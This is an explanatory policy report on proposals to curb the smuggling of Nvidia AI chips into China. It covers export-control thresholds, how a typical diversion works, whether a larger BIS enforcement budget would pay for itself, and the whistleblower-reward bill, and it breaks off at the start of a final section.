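# Proposals to strengthen enforcement against AI chip smuggling

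## What is AI chip smuggling, and who enforces the rules against it?

AI chip smuggling means using concealment, false papers or front companies to get processors to buyers or countries that US export rules bar from having them. Companies use these processors to train and run large AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them and sells them under names such as H100, H200 and Blackwell. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to send the most capable ones to China, but many arrive without one.

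Smuggling is intentional diversion. Diversion covers any movement of a controlled chip to a user, use or country that the rules do not allow, even if the first seller acted honestly.

Few people now deny that AI chip smuggling happens. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper by three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls diversion to China "indisputable". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). People disagree about how many chips get through and what would stop them without imposing an unacceptable burden.

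### Which chips need a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules, issues the licences and enforces both. Its main powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA).

BIS scores chips on "total processing performance", which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The basic threshold is 4,800. BIS also divides the score by the area of the silicon to get a "performance density", so that the rules cover smaller chips that a buyer could wire together in large numbers.

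The H200 has the same processor as the H100 with more memory, and gets the same score. A Blackwell B200 scores about 36,000. A bill now before Congress, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), would set a second threshold at 21,000, between the scores of the H200 and the B200. It would temporarily ban sales to China of chips above that threshold. For controlled chips below it, the bill as introduced would make BIS refuse every licence for China until 14 days after the Commerce Department sends Congress a national AI strategy. BIS could then resume approving sales case by case.

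Whether the sale of a high-scoring chip needs a licence also depends on the buyer and the intended use. A German university can ordinarily buy a server full of H200s without a licence, but a company in Shanghai cannot, and neither can its subsidiary in Singapore, because the requirement depends on where the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered. An exporter also needs a licence to sell controlled goods to any foreign party on BIS's Entity List, wherever that party is. An exporter who knows that a customer will use the chips in, say, a Chinese military programme needs a licence even if the customer's location would not otherwise require one.

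Chips that require a licence can still be exported legally. The Trump administration published a rule in January 2026 that allows H200 sales to China case by case. Companies have sought permission to send 3.4 million AI chips to Chinese buyers, and BIS has approved 879,868, including 150,000 for Tencent, according to congressional records described in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). It is unclear how many of those chips arrived, and Faisal reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s. Licensing complicates enforcement in a way that a flat ban would not, because a Chinese data centre can hold both legal and smuggled H200s that only serial numbers and paperwork distinguish.

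The United States imposed the controls mainly to keep the chips out of Chinese military and intelligence projects, and more broadly to preserve its lead in advanced AI. Chinese developers want the chips for ordinary commercial reasons. Nvidia's products are faster than the domestic alternatives, in larger supply, and supported by more mature software. Only two of 22 notable AI models built entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security.

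### How a diversion works

Reported cases vary, but a typical one runs along a chain like this.

Nvidia designs the chip, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan fabricates it, and a server builder such as Dell or Supermicro mounts eight of them in a machine that sells for several hundred thousand dollars. Nvidia knows the server builder well but may know very little about who ends up with the machine. Each chip has a serial number, so an investigator who finds a chip in the wrong place can in principle trace it back to this stage if each seller along the way kept a record.

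The server builder sells to a distributor, and the distributor sells to a reseller in a third country, often one where a local buyer needs no licence. The reseller may be only a few months old. The deal is easiest to stop at this stage, because the goods have not yet moved and the seller need only ask obvious questions, such as whether the customer has a data centre, a contract for electricity, or any history of buying servers.

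Sellers have little legal incentive to press for the answers. Grunewald and Fist explain that exporters face criminal punishment only for wilful violations, so a company that learns less about its customers runs less risk. BIS can impose civil fines without proving that the company knew about the violation, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so. In December 2024 the majority staff of a Senate investigations subcommittee urged BIS to treat a failure to look into red flags as a knowing violation.

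If the seller does ask who will use the chips, the reseller provides a false end-user certificate, a signed statement of who will use the goods, where and for what. The certificate names a shell company or a real business that has agreed to lend its name. An official can detect the lie through an end-use check, which is a visit before or after shipment to confirm that the buyer is real and that the servers are where they should be. The result can depend on when the official visits, because servers that are in place in the first week may be gone six months later.

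A freight forwarder then collects the servers and sends them to China, perhaps through another port. Most of the Chinese chip sellers who spoke to journalists said that they use several distributors, set up shell companies overseas and hide their shipments by simple means, such as labelling them as tea or toys. Customs officers would spot a false label if they opened the crate, but they open only a small share of shipments, and officers in transit countries are mostly looking for other things.

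Once in China, the chips go to the customer who ordered them or onto the open market. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 domestic listings for controlled chips. One smuggler in the press reports handled an order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. At eight chips per server, the order came to just 300 machines, so a modest amount of freight can be worth a lot of money.

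The same press reports suggest that smuggled chips in 2024 cost not much more than legal ones in the United States, and that buyers waited weeks for them rather than months. Smugglers would have charged more if they had faced a serious risk of losing their cargo or going to prison.

Evidence of smuggling tends to get stronger as servers move along the supply chain, but it also gets harder to act on. An odd order from a new reseller proves very little, though the distributor can refuse it. A listing in Shenzhen for a thousand H100s is close to proof of smuggling, but US officials cannot seize chips in China.

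Some Chinese companies rent computing time on chips in foreign data centres instead of bringing the chips into China. Whether this breaks any rules is a separate legal question, and it is one of the questions about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips.

### Who does what

BIS has its own investigators and can punish companies without going to court. It can fine them, bar them from handling US exports, or put them on the Entity List. It also keeps an Unverified List of foreign parties whose good faith it could not confirm, usually because an end-use check failed or never took place. BIS needs the Justice Department to send anyone to prison, and prosecutors must prove to a jury that the defendant broke the rules on purpose.

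Two parts of the Department of Homeland Security share the work. Homeland Security Investigations pursues smuggling networks of all kinds, including those that move chips, and takes its cases to the same prosecutors. Customs and Border Protection screens the declarations that exporters file for outgoing cargo, and it can detain or seize a shipment at a US port, which is known as interdiction. Many chips never pass through a US port, because suppliers in Asia fabricate them and assemble many of the servers, so interdiction cannot stop them.

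US export rules apply to a controlled chip wherever it goes, so a reseller in Singapore who sends one on to China without a licence has broken American law. But US agents have no power to search a warehouse or arrest a suspect in another country. They depend on the host government for permission to visit, for evidence and for extradition.

BIS posts very few export control officers abroad to carry out end-use checks. Grunewald and Fist counted six for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. As of May 2024, BIS reportedly had two Mandarin speakers on its staff. BIS can do even less inside China, because Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments restrict its investigations. The Chinese government also objects to the controls themselves. Its embassy in Washington has told the United States to "stop blocking and hobbling Chinese companies" (quoted in Chow (2026), *Beijing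 denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Governments in the transit countries sometimes act against smuggling. Singapore arrested three people on suspicion of diverting AI servers worth $390 million. Prosecutors charged them with defrauding the companies that supplied the servers, which is an offence under Singapore's own law. A foreign government will generally enforce its own laws rather than America's, so the outcome depends on whether the smuggler also broke a local law.

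BIS can still cut a foreign company off from future American goods. That threat is serious for a distributor with a business to protect, but it matters little to a shell company whose owner planned to close it after a couple of shipments.

The lack of access also explains why there is so little hard evidence. Independent researchers exposed the flow of Western chips into Russian weapons largely because Ukrainian soldiers captured the weapons and took them apart. Grunewald and Fist point out that nobody in China has a comparable opportunity or motive, and that anyone who tried to gather such evidence there would risk retaliation from the security services. The small number of confirmed cases is therefore a poor measure of how many chips are getting through.

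### How many chips get through

Grunewald and Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Their probabilistic model extrapolates from cases reported in the press and discounts for the chance that some reports are wrong. They also use it to estimate that smuggled chips supplied between 1 and 40 percent of the AI training computing power China acquired that year, with a median of 10 percent. They write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips were smuggled, a firmer claim than their range supports. In September 2026, CSET still described the exact volume as unknown.

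### What the proposals would change

Whether someone smuggles chips depends on how likely they are to get caught, how severe the consequences would be, how hard the chips are to buy, and how much time they have to move them before a new rule takes effect. Each of the main proposals aims to change one or two of these factors.

| Proposal | How it would work | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Larger enforcement budget | BIS hires more investigators, analysts and officers abroad | Chance of detection |
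| Rewards for whistleblowers | Insiders who report a violation receive part of the fine | Chance of detection |
| Higher penalties | Violators face larger fines or longer sentences | Cost of being caught |
| Certification of buyers | Buyers sign a statement of who will use the chips, where and for what | Ease of buying; also the cost of being caught, since a false statement is evidence |
| Checks after delivery | Officials visit data centres, or technical tests show whether a chip is near its declared place (location verification) | Chance of detection |
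| Shorter grace periods | New rules and sanctions take effect sooner after their announcement | Time available to evade |
| Shared intelligence | Agencies, allies and chip companies pass one another leads | Chance of detection |

Most of the proposals on the list focus on detection, which fits what is known about the trade. Doubling a fine does little to deter people who expect never to pay it. The proposal to license sales of weaker chips to China is instead meant to reduce demand for smuggled ones.

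### Where Congress stood in early December 2026

BIS can adopt some of these measures under its existing powers. Others need a new law, and the most likely way to pass one in 2026 was through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Congress has passed this defence bill every year for more than half a century, so members try to attach measures to it that might never get a separate vote.

In mid-July three chip-related bills went into the manager's amendment to the Senate's NDAA, a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill put forward together. A news item on the website of the sponsor of one of them, Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), identified the three:

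- The AI OVERWATCH Act, which Banks, a Republican, introduced on 30 April with Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and four other senators. The version in the amendment would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for 18 months, down from two years in an earlier draft. For less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that a sale meets several conditions before it approves a licence, according to Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).
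- The Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have some mechanism for detecting diversion.
- The MATCH Act, which would press allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

Only the Chip Security Act is mainly about smuggling. The AI OVERWATCH Act mainly changes which sales are legal, and the MATCH Act concerns China's ability to make its own chips.

The amendment soon stalled for reasons unrelated to chips. Senate Democrats voted on 14 July against opening debate on the NDAA, objecting to the war with Iran and the size of the defence budget. MeriTalk reported that the House passed its own version on 22 July, largely along party lines. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) still compared the House bill with a Senate committee's draft.

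The three bills survived the delay, and by early December the leaders of both chambers had agreed to put them in the final text. The last approval needed was from Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, who first signalled support on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day Al-Eqtisadiah, a Saudi business newspaper, reported in *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026) that negotiators had made only slight changes to the bills and expected to release the full package within days. BIS had already issued its own rule in November, a first step towards keeping Chinese companies away from clusters of chips large enough to train advanced models.

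Both chambers still had to pass the NDAA, and the president had to sign it. The White House had not publicly backed the three bills. President Trump had said repeatedly that China should not get Blackwell chips. That matches the aim of the AI OVERWATCH Act's ban, but it does not commit him to any position on tracking or chipmaking equipment. Congress could also still drop the bills late in the process, as it did with the GAIN AI Act, an earlier Banks measure that would have let American customers buy advanced chips first. The Senate passed that act in 2025, but Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and the final defence bill left it out.

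## Would a larger enforcement budget pay for itself?

Congress sets BIS's budget in an annual spending bill, separate from the NDAA. The Trump administration has asked for a large increase two years in a row and argues that fines would cover the cost. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that fining companies would bring in "way, way more revenue", according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026).

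Lutnick claims that the added fines would exceed the added cost. Supporters of a bigger budget also argue on security grounds that a dollar spent on enforcement keeps more computing power out of China than a dollar spent on something else. Either claim could be true without the other. An enforcement team could collect a huge fine from an American company over software it sold years ago without stopping any chips, and deterring every smuggler would bring in no fines.

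### What BIS asked for and what it got

BIS asked for $303 million for fiscal 2026, up from $191 million the year before. The House Appropriations Committee proposed the full amount (Export Compliance Daily, *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS*, 2025), but its Senate counterpart approved only $211 million (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version*, 2025). Congress settled on $235 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee's summary of the final deal. The bill became law on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year (LegiList, *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations*, 2026).

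For fiscal 2027 the request rose to $450 million. The House Appropriations Committee's bill would grant all of it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill, released on 12 November, would give BIS $414.2 million, according to the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* (2026). The committees are closer than they were a year earlier, but neither bill was law by early December. Congress had passed a stopgap lasting until 11 December (Smith, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, 2026). Agencies generally spend at about the previous year's rate under a stopgap, so BIS started the fiscal year without the new money.

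Even money that Congress approves may not reach the bureau. In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million, or 10.5 percent of BIS's budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. The Republican chair and the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee both objected. Key House members had earlier rejected BIS's requests for more funding in the 2024 budget because they wanted stricter export controls first, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*.

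Outside groups have mostly backed the administration's figures. Grunewald and Fist urged Congress to grant the fiscal 2026 request in full, though they put it at $313 million. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked Congress to fund the fiscal 2027 increase in full. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Spreadsheets vs. Smugglers* also favours more money, but ranks better technology as BIS's greatest need.

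### What the money would buy

Most of the increase would pay for investigators. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that the enforcement unit's budget would grow from $122 million to $301 million and its posts from 299 to 669 (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). He said the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", though the request would little more than double its staff. The new staff would include 290 agents and 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*.

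The request also covers 38 engineers and other technical experts. Before investigators can get a warrant or file charges, they have to establish that an item needed a licence. An engineer makes that decision and may later explain it to a jury. In 2025 BIS had 33 technical staff doing this work for about 150 criminal investigators. If BIS hired only agents, many of their cases would be delayed until an engineer was available.

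The best evidence that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is short of people is its workload. Its *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) gives an average of 23 cases per field agent in 2025, but elsewhere gives the figure as 26, plus 19 leads. Agents who do similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations typically have 6 to 10 cases. BIS calculated that 193 more agents would bring its average down to that range. The arithmetic roughly works, since 150 agents with 23 cases each have 3,450 in total, or about 10 each if spread across 343 agents. But the calculation assumes that the new agents would find no new cases, and finding new cases is much of the reason to hire them.

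The overseas staff has been even smaller. Grunewald and Fist reported in 2025 that a single export control officer handled investigations, inspections and contact with local companies for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Consistent with that, BIS's own list from that year showed 12 officers abroad, and Singapore was the only Southeast Asian city with an officer. Matthew Axelrod, then the head of export enforcement, said in September 2024 that BIS sometimes flew agents out from the United States to inspect buyers in regions with no officer, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024).

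The number has since grown. In July 2026, Kessler said BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65. He did not say how many were in Southeast Asia, so the old figure of one may be out of date. The two totals may not be strictly comparable, because "enforcement officials" could include staff other than export control officers.

Hiring on this scale would be new for BIS. The bureau added 182 funded posts between fiscal 2013 and 2024, while its budget roughly doubled, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. The fiscal 2027 request would add 370 in the enforcement unit alone. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last done bureau-wide workforce planning in 2016. New agents need training and experienced colleagues to learn from, and a bureau that doubles its staff quickly will have few experienced people to spare. Results might therefore lag the funding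 by two or three years.

### Do fines cover the cost?

In the most precise version of the argument, Grunewald and Fist write that better enforcement of the chip controls "could likely pay for itself", and that civil penalties on 2,100 H100s a year would cover the fiscal 2026 increase. They put the requested increase at $122 million, so the penalties would have to average about $58,000 per chip. At the same rate, covering the $215 million increase for fiscal 2027 would require penalties on about 3,700 chips. Both chip counts are small compared with their median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024.

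Penalties would be hard to collect. Grunewald and Fist report that the Chinese buyer in the $120 million order for 2,400 H100s used a Malaysian shell company that a broker had helped it set up. By their calculation, a penalty on that one order would have covered the whole budget increase, but a shell company has no reason to pay BIS. Penalties would cover the increase only if investigators could trace the chips to a business with assets in the United States and show that it broke the rules.

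BIS's past penalties give a better idea of what to expect, though they vary widely. Kessler put the total at $16 million in 2024 and $324 million in 2025. The enforcement unit's budget was $86 million in fiscal 2024, so the 2024 penalties covered less than a fifth of that amount, while the 2025 penalties would have covered it almost four times. Kessler said that by July 2026 BIS had imposed twice as much in administrative penalties as in all of 2025.

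A few settlements account for much of this. The three that Kessler named from the previous year came to $383 million, which is more than the total for 2025:

- $252 million from Applied Materials, over chipmaking equipment
- $95 million from Cadence Design Systems, over chip design software
- $36 million from Bosch, over micro-electronics and automotive software

Earlier penalty totals also depended on single cases. ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, agreed in 2017 to $1.19 billion in combined penalties from the Commerce, Justice and Treasury departments. In 2023, BIS fined Seagate, a hard drive maker, $300 million.

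BIS has smoothed out these swings with a long-run average, telling Congress in 2025 that each special agent had generated more than $3.3 million in penalties a year since 2012. That figure is hard to reconcile with the others, because at that rate 150 agents would generate about $500 million a year, and even 100 would generate $330 million, more than BIS imposed in 2025. The average may include fines by other agencies in joint cases. Either way, it is a poor guide to an ordinary year, such as the one BIS reported in the same document, when it imposed about $6.5 million in civil penalties and nearly $5 million in criminal fines.

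The 2025 jump in fines is also weak evidence that a larger budget produces larger fines, because BIS did not have a larger budget that year. A change in legal approach explains at least some of the jump. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) reports that in the Cadence case, BIS relied on what the exporter had reason to know, including its awareness of a "high probability" of a violation, and not only on actual knowledge. BIS could take the same approach with its existing staff. The legal maximum partly determines how much further it could raise fines.

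BIS says its agents' workload keeps them from following up many potential violations and reduces the fines it collects. If each agent has 19 leads waiting, the first new agents should have good cases to choose from, but the hundredth might not, because BIS would presumably have assigned the most promising ones by then.

### A break-even example

A new team of ten agents would cost about $5.2 million a year. That is about the size of a typical BIS field office, according to a former senior agent quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025). Roll Call reported that the Commerce Department put the cost of 290 agents and 23 support staff at nearly $152 million, or about $524,000 per agent with support included.

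The number of cases is harder to estimate. BIS brought nearly 70 administrative actions in the fiscal year covered by its 2025 report to Congress, but 42 of those denied export privileges to people already convicted in court. That leaves about 28 actions for 150 agents, or roughly two a year for every ten agents. Not all of the 28 will have ended in a fine, so two fines a year is a high estimate.

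If there were 28 cases in each year, the average fine was about $570,000 in 2024 and $11.6 million in 2025. We also assume that the government collects 80 percent of the fines, since some defendants cannot pay and BIS sometimes suspends part of a penalty.

| | At 2024 penalty levels | At 2025 penalty levels |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the team | $5.2 million | $5.2 million |
| Cases ending in a fine | 2 | 2 |
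| Average fine | $570,000 | $11.6 million |
| Share collected | 80% | 80% |
| Fines received | $0.9 million | $18.6 million |
| Received per dollar spent | $0.18 | $3.57 |

If the team finishes two cases a year and collects 80% of the fines, it needs an average fine of $3.25 million to cover its $5.2 million cost ($5.2 million ÷ (2 × 0.8)). That is nearly six times the 2024 average. If smaller workloads let the team finish four cases a year, the break-even fine would fall to about $1.6 million, still almost three times the 2024 average.

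The average fine needed to cover the team's cost rises if fines are delayed. If the government pays for the team for ten years but collects no fines until the fourth year, the average fine has to be about $4.6 million.

One big case can change the result. Eighty percent of a fine like Cadence's is $76 million, enough to fund the team for more than 14 years. Two extra fines of that size every year would pay for all 290 agents. Nobody knows whether there are two more such violations a year to find, or whether the new agents would find them. A larger budget could plausibly pay for itself over a decade, but counting on that in any particular year would be risky.

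None of this money would go to BIS. Fines go to the Treasury, so the bureau could have a record year for penalties and still face a budget cut. The Foundation for American Innovation points to a House Foreign Affairs Committee recommendation to charge a modest fee on some licence applications, so that the bureau's budget would grow and shrink with demand. A Senate bill on whistleblowers would put some of the fines into a fund for rewards and related work.

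The large fines also came from a different kind of offender, since none of the five big cases involved smuggled AI chips. The server case that Kessler cited led to the indictment of three people accused of a multibillion-dollar scheme to divert servers with advanced chips through Southeast Asia. Prosecutors may send such people to prison, but they are unlikely to recover anything close to $252 million from them. A bureau that had to cover its budget with fines would be tempted to pursue solvent American exporters instead of smugglers. It could both raise money and deter smuggling by fining a server builder or distributor that ignored obvious warning signs, since such a company can pay and others would notice.

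### What would it cost to keep one chip out of China?

The security claim should be judged instead by the cost of the added enforcement per chip it keeps out of China. The fiscal 2027 request would add $179 million a year to the enforcement unit. No study has measured how much smuggling this would prevent, so the table below uses reductions of 5 and 20 percent. It applies them to the low end and the median of Grunewald and Fist's estimate for 2024, and to 300,000 chips as a stand-in for their upper figure of "several hundred thousand".

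| Chips smuggled a year | Cost per chip if smuggling falls 5% | Cost per chip if smuggling falls 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $358,000 | $89,500 |
| 140,000 | $25,600 | $6,400 |
| 300,000 | $11,900 | $3,000 |

These figures count the entire budget increase as spending on AI chip enforcement, even though the same agents would also pursue exports to Russia and Iran, and they leave out fines. Both make enforcement look more expensive than it is. On the other hand, the figures are based on the assumptions that smuggling would continue at its 2024 level without enforcement and that a buyer who loses a shipment does not replace it. If half the blocked buyers found other equally powerful chips, the cost per chip would double.

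One rough benchmark is the $50,000 per chip that the buyer paid in the order for 2,400 H100s. At the median estimate of smuggling, enforcement would cost less than that for each diversion it prevented if it prevented about 3,600 a year, or 2.6 percent of the total, which seems achievable. If smuggling is near the low end of the range, BIS would have to prevent more than a third of it to meet the same benchmark. Whether a larger budget would pay for itself depends more on the amount of smuggling, which is uncertain by a factor of about 30, than on anything in the budget.

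A Blackwell B200 scores about 2.3 times as high as an H100 on the government's measure of chip performance, so stopping one denies China more than twice as much computing power as stopping an H100. As smugglers move to newer chips, the same number of successful cases should do more for security.

Grunewald and Fist estimate that chip smugglers can spend more than 15 times as much on their operations as BIS can spend on enforcing the chip controls. They put BIS's 2024 enforcement budget at $55 million, but that matches only the part BIS classifies as defence-related, and the full budget was $86 million. If they used the smaller figure to calculate their ratio, the true ratio is closer to ten. Their argument about resources still holds, because a shell company takes hours or days to set up and can take years to investigate.

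### Would other spending do more?

Officers abroad look like a better use of the money than agents at home, because most of the diversion happens abroad. BIS's fiscal 2026 request included $19.5 million for overseas enforcement, which would have raised the number of officers to 30. If that sum covered all 30, each would have cost about $650,000. An officer would meet the benchmark of $50,000 per chip by preventing the diversion of 13 chips a year, fewer than two servers' worth. Host governments decide what an officer may inspect, so returns would fall if BIS sent officers to countries that let them inspect little.

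Data systems may be cheaper still. BIS agents work with web searches and "giant spreadsheets", according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* (2022) that relatively modest investments could make analysts 5 to 10 times as productive. According to Grunewald and Fist, CSIS recommended $25 million for data, software and training.

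An official said in a speech published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that the bureau had about 40 analysts, at a time when the United States made more than 32 million exports a year of dual-use goods, which are civilian goods with military uses. Making those analysts five times as productive would be like hiring 160 more. At about $486,000 each, the average cost of the positions in the Commerce Department's request, 160 analysts would cost about $78 million a year.

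That comparison overstates the case for the software. The CSIS estimate is a projection, and government computer projects often disappoint. Faster analysts would also produce more leads for agents who already have too many. But new agents working from the same spreadsheets would spend much of their time on searches that a better system could do in seconds. It probably makes sense to fix the data early, while the bureau is still recruiting.

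More staff would not necessarily mean more work on AI chips. BIS also enforces sanctions-related controls on Russia, and part of the fiscal 2027 increase is unrelated to smuggling, since Kessler asked for another $20 million for investigations under Section 232, the law that lets the president impose tariffs on national security grounds. The workload is also growing. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule that added controls on advanced chips and on some foreign data centres that offer remote access to computing power. A larger staff also cannot help with a case that senior officials do not want to pursue.

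BIS could also undercut its investigators by neglecting the companies that screen buyers. *More Guards, No Guides*, by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, describes the fiscal 2027 request as almost entirely about enforcement, with little support for licensing. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that official training and outreach had already slowed by September 2026. A distributor who recognises a suspicious order can refuse it at almost no cost to the government. If BIS cuts outreach to distributors to fund new agents, some of the diversions those agents investigate will be ones that outreach could have prevented.

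## Would cash rewards bring insiders forward?

Under the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, people who report export violations would receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines the government collects as a result. Its supporters want to reach people who see a diversion firsthand, such as a salesperson at a server builder, a clerk at a freight forwarder or a technician at a data centre.

Without such people, BIS can miss even very large violations. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, reportedly made enough silicon for Huawei, a Chinese company on the Entity List, to build more than a million AI chips. According to *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025), the violation came to light only after the research firm TechInsights examined a Huawei chip and concluded that TSMC had apparently made it. TSMC then reported the matter to US authorities, but it had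 already shipped millions of chips. Grunewald calculates that an insider who reported the violation when TSMC was halfway through could have earned more than $150 million under the bill.

### Progress through Congress

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, introduced the bill on 10 April 2025 (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Introduce Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American AI Chips*, 2025). After the bill had spent 13 months in the Senate Banking Committee, the Senate removed it from the committee on 20 May 2026, replaced its entire text with a revised version from Rounds (reprinted in the Congressional Record, 2026), and passed it without objection. There was no recorded vote, so the bill's passage doesn't show how many senators strongly support it.

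Representatives Tom Kean, a Republican, and Julie Johnson, a Democrat, introduced a House version in late 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 1 on 22 April 2026, according to the committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). It was still waiting for a vote of the full House on 11 June, according to a law firm's article, whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026).

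A week later Kean also filed the text as an amendment to the House's defence bill, the NDAA. Members file many more of these amendments than the House votes on. The whistleblower bill was not one of the three chip bills that congressional leaders had agreed by early December to put in the final NDAA. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

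### Who could report, and what they would get

The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, as passed by the US Senate, would let almost anyone claim a reward, including people who are not US citizens. The exceptions are federal employees doing their jobs and people on three government blacklists: the Treasury's sanctions list, BIS's list of people it has barred from US exports, and the Entity List.

The information has to be new to the Commerce Department, and the tipster has to offer it before an official asks. It can come from the tipster's own knowledge or from "analysis", so an outsider who spotted a diversion in public trade records might qualify. Only individuals can claim a reward, so TechInsights could not have collected one as a company, though the engineers who examined the Huawei chip might have.

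People who learn of a violation through compliance or audit work generally cannot collect a reward. This is a serious limit, because they are often the first to notice a suspicious order. The bill makes exceptions if the company is obstructing an investigation, if reporting is necessary to stop "significant financial harm", or if 120 days have passed since the person raised the problem internally. The second exception suits chip smuggling poorly, because the main harm is to national security. The third might not apply until long after the servers have reached China.

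The reward would be between 10 and 30 percent of the money the government collects, not of the fine it announces. The Commerce Department would set the percentage based on how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was.

Kean's June text, titled *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), has the same range but differs on several other points:

| | Senate version, May 2026 | House amendment, June 2026 |
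|---|---|---|
| Is a reward guaranteed? | No, Commerce "may" pay | Yes, Commerce "shall" pay |
| Minimum fine | None | More than $1 million |
| Sworn statement | Required for a reward | Not required |
| Joint reports | Equal shares | Commerce decides the split |
| Updates to the tipster | Every 90 days | Within 60 days, then every 180 |

The House text would give insiders more certainty of a reward in big cases but no reward in small ones. Its minimum applies to the fine BIS imposes, while the reward is a share of what BIS collects, which produces odd results. An insider who exposed a company that paid a $900,000 fine in full would get nothing, but one who exposed a company that paid almost none of a $5 million fine would qualify for a share of the small amount collected.

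### Anonymity, retaliation and deadlines

A tipster could report anonymously, including through a lawyer, but the Commerce Department could require their name before paying. Officials would have to keep the tipster's identity confidential unless the law required them to disclose it to a defendant in a public proceeding. But they could share it with other agencies, including foreign police.

Employers could not fire, demote, threaten or harass someone for reporting. An employee who suffered retaliation would generally have six years to sue in a US federal court for reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs.

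The Senate version defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Commerce Department, so a company might argue that it was free to fire an employee who had told only a manager. The Supreme Court read similar wording in securities law that way in 2018, in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*. Kean's text covers employees who report internally first, and it bars employers from stopping staff who want to contact the department.

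The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) would give the Commerce Department 120 days to open the programme, and 60 days to decide whether each report is credible and, if so, start a formal investigation. As first introduced, the bill also required the department to finish most investigations within 180 days and to update tipsters every 30 days. The version that passed requires only that investigations end within "a reasonable amount of time". The original limit was probably unrealistic for cases that involve several countries, but without it, insiders can't tell how long a reward might take.

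### Where the money would come from

A new Export Compliance Accountability Fund would pay for rewards, for reviewing and investigating tips, and for running the reporting website. After paying outstanding rewards, BIS could spend what was left on other enforcement. At the end of each year, unspent money would go to the Treasury, apart from a reserve. The Senate version would reserve enough for the rewards the department expected to pay, while Kean's would reserve at least $100 million.

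Supporters have said this programme needs no new money. *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank where Grunewald works, expects BIS's existing penalties to build up the fund over a year or two. Under the bill, however, only fines from cases that started with a tip or depend on one would go into the fund. BIS would have to cover the costs from its ordinary budget until the first of those fines arrived, which could take years. Until then, the programme would compete for money with the agents who are supposed to follow up its leads.

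To keep BIS from pursuing fines for revenue, IAPS would limit the fund to rewards and the programme's own costs.

### What a tipster can claim today

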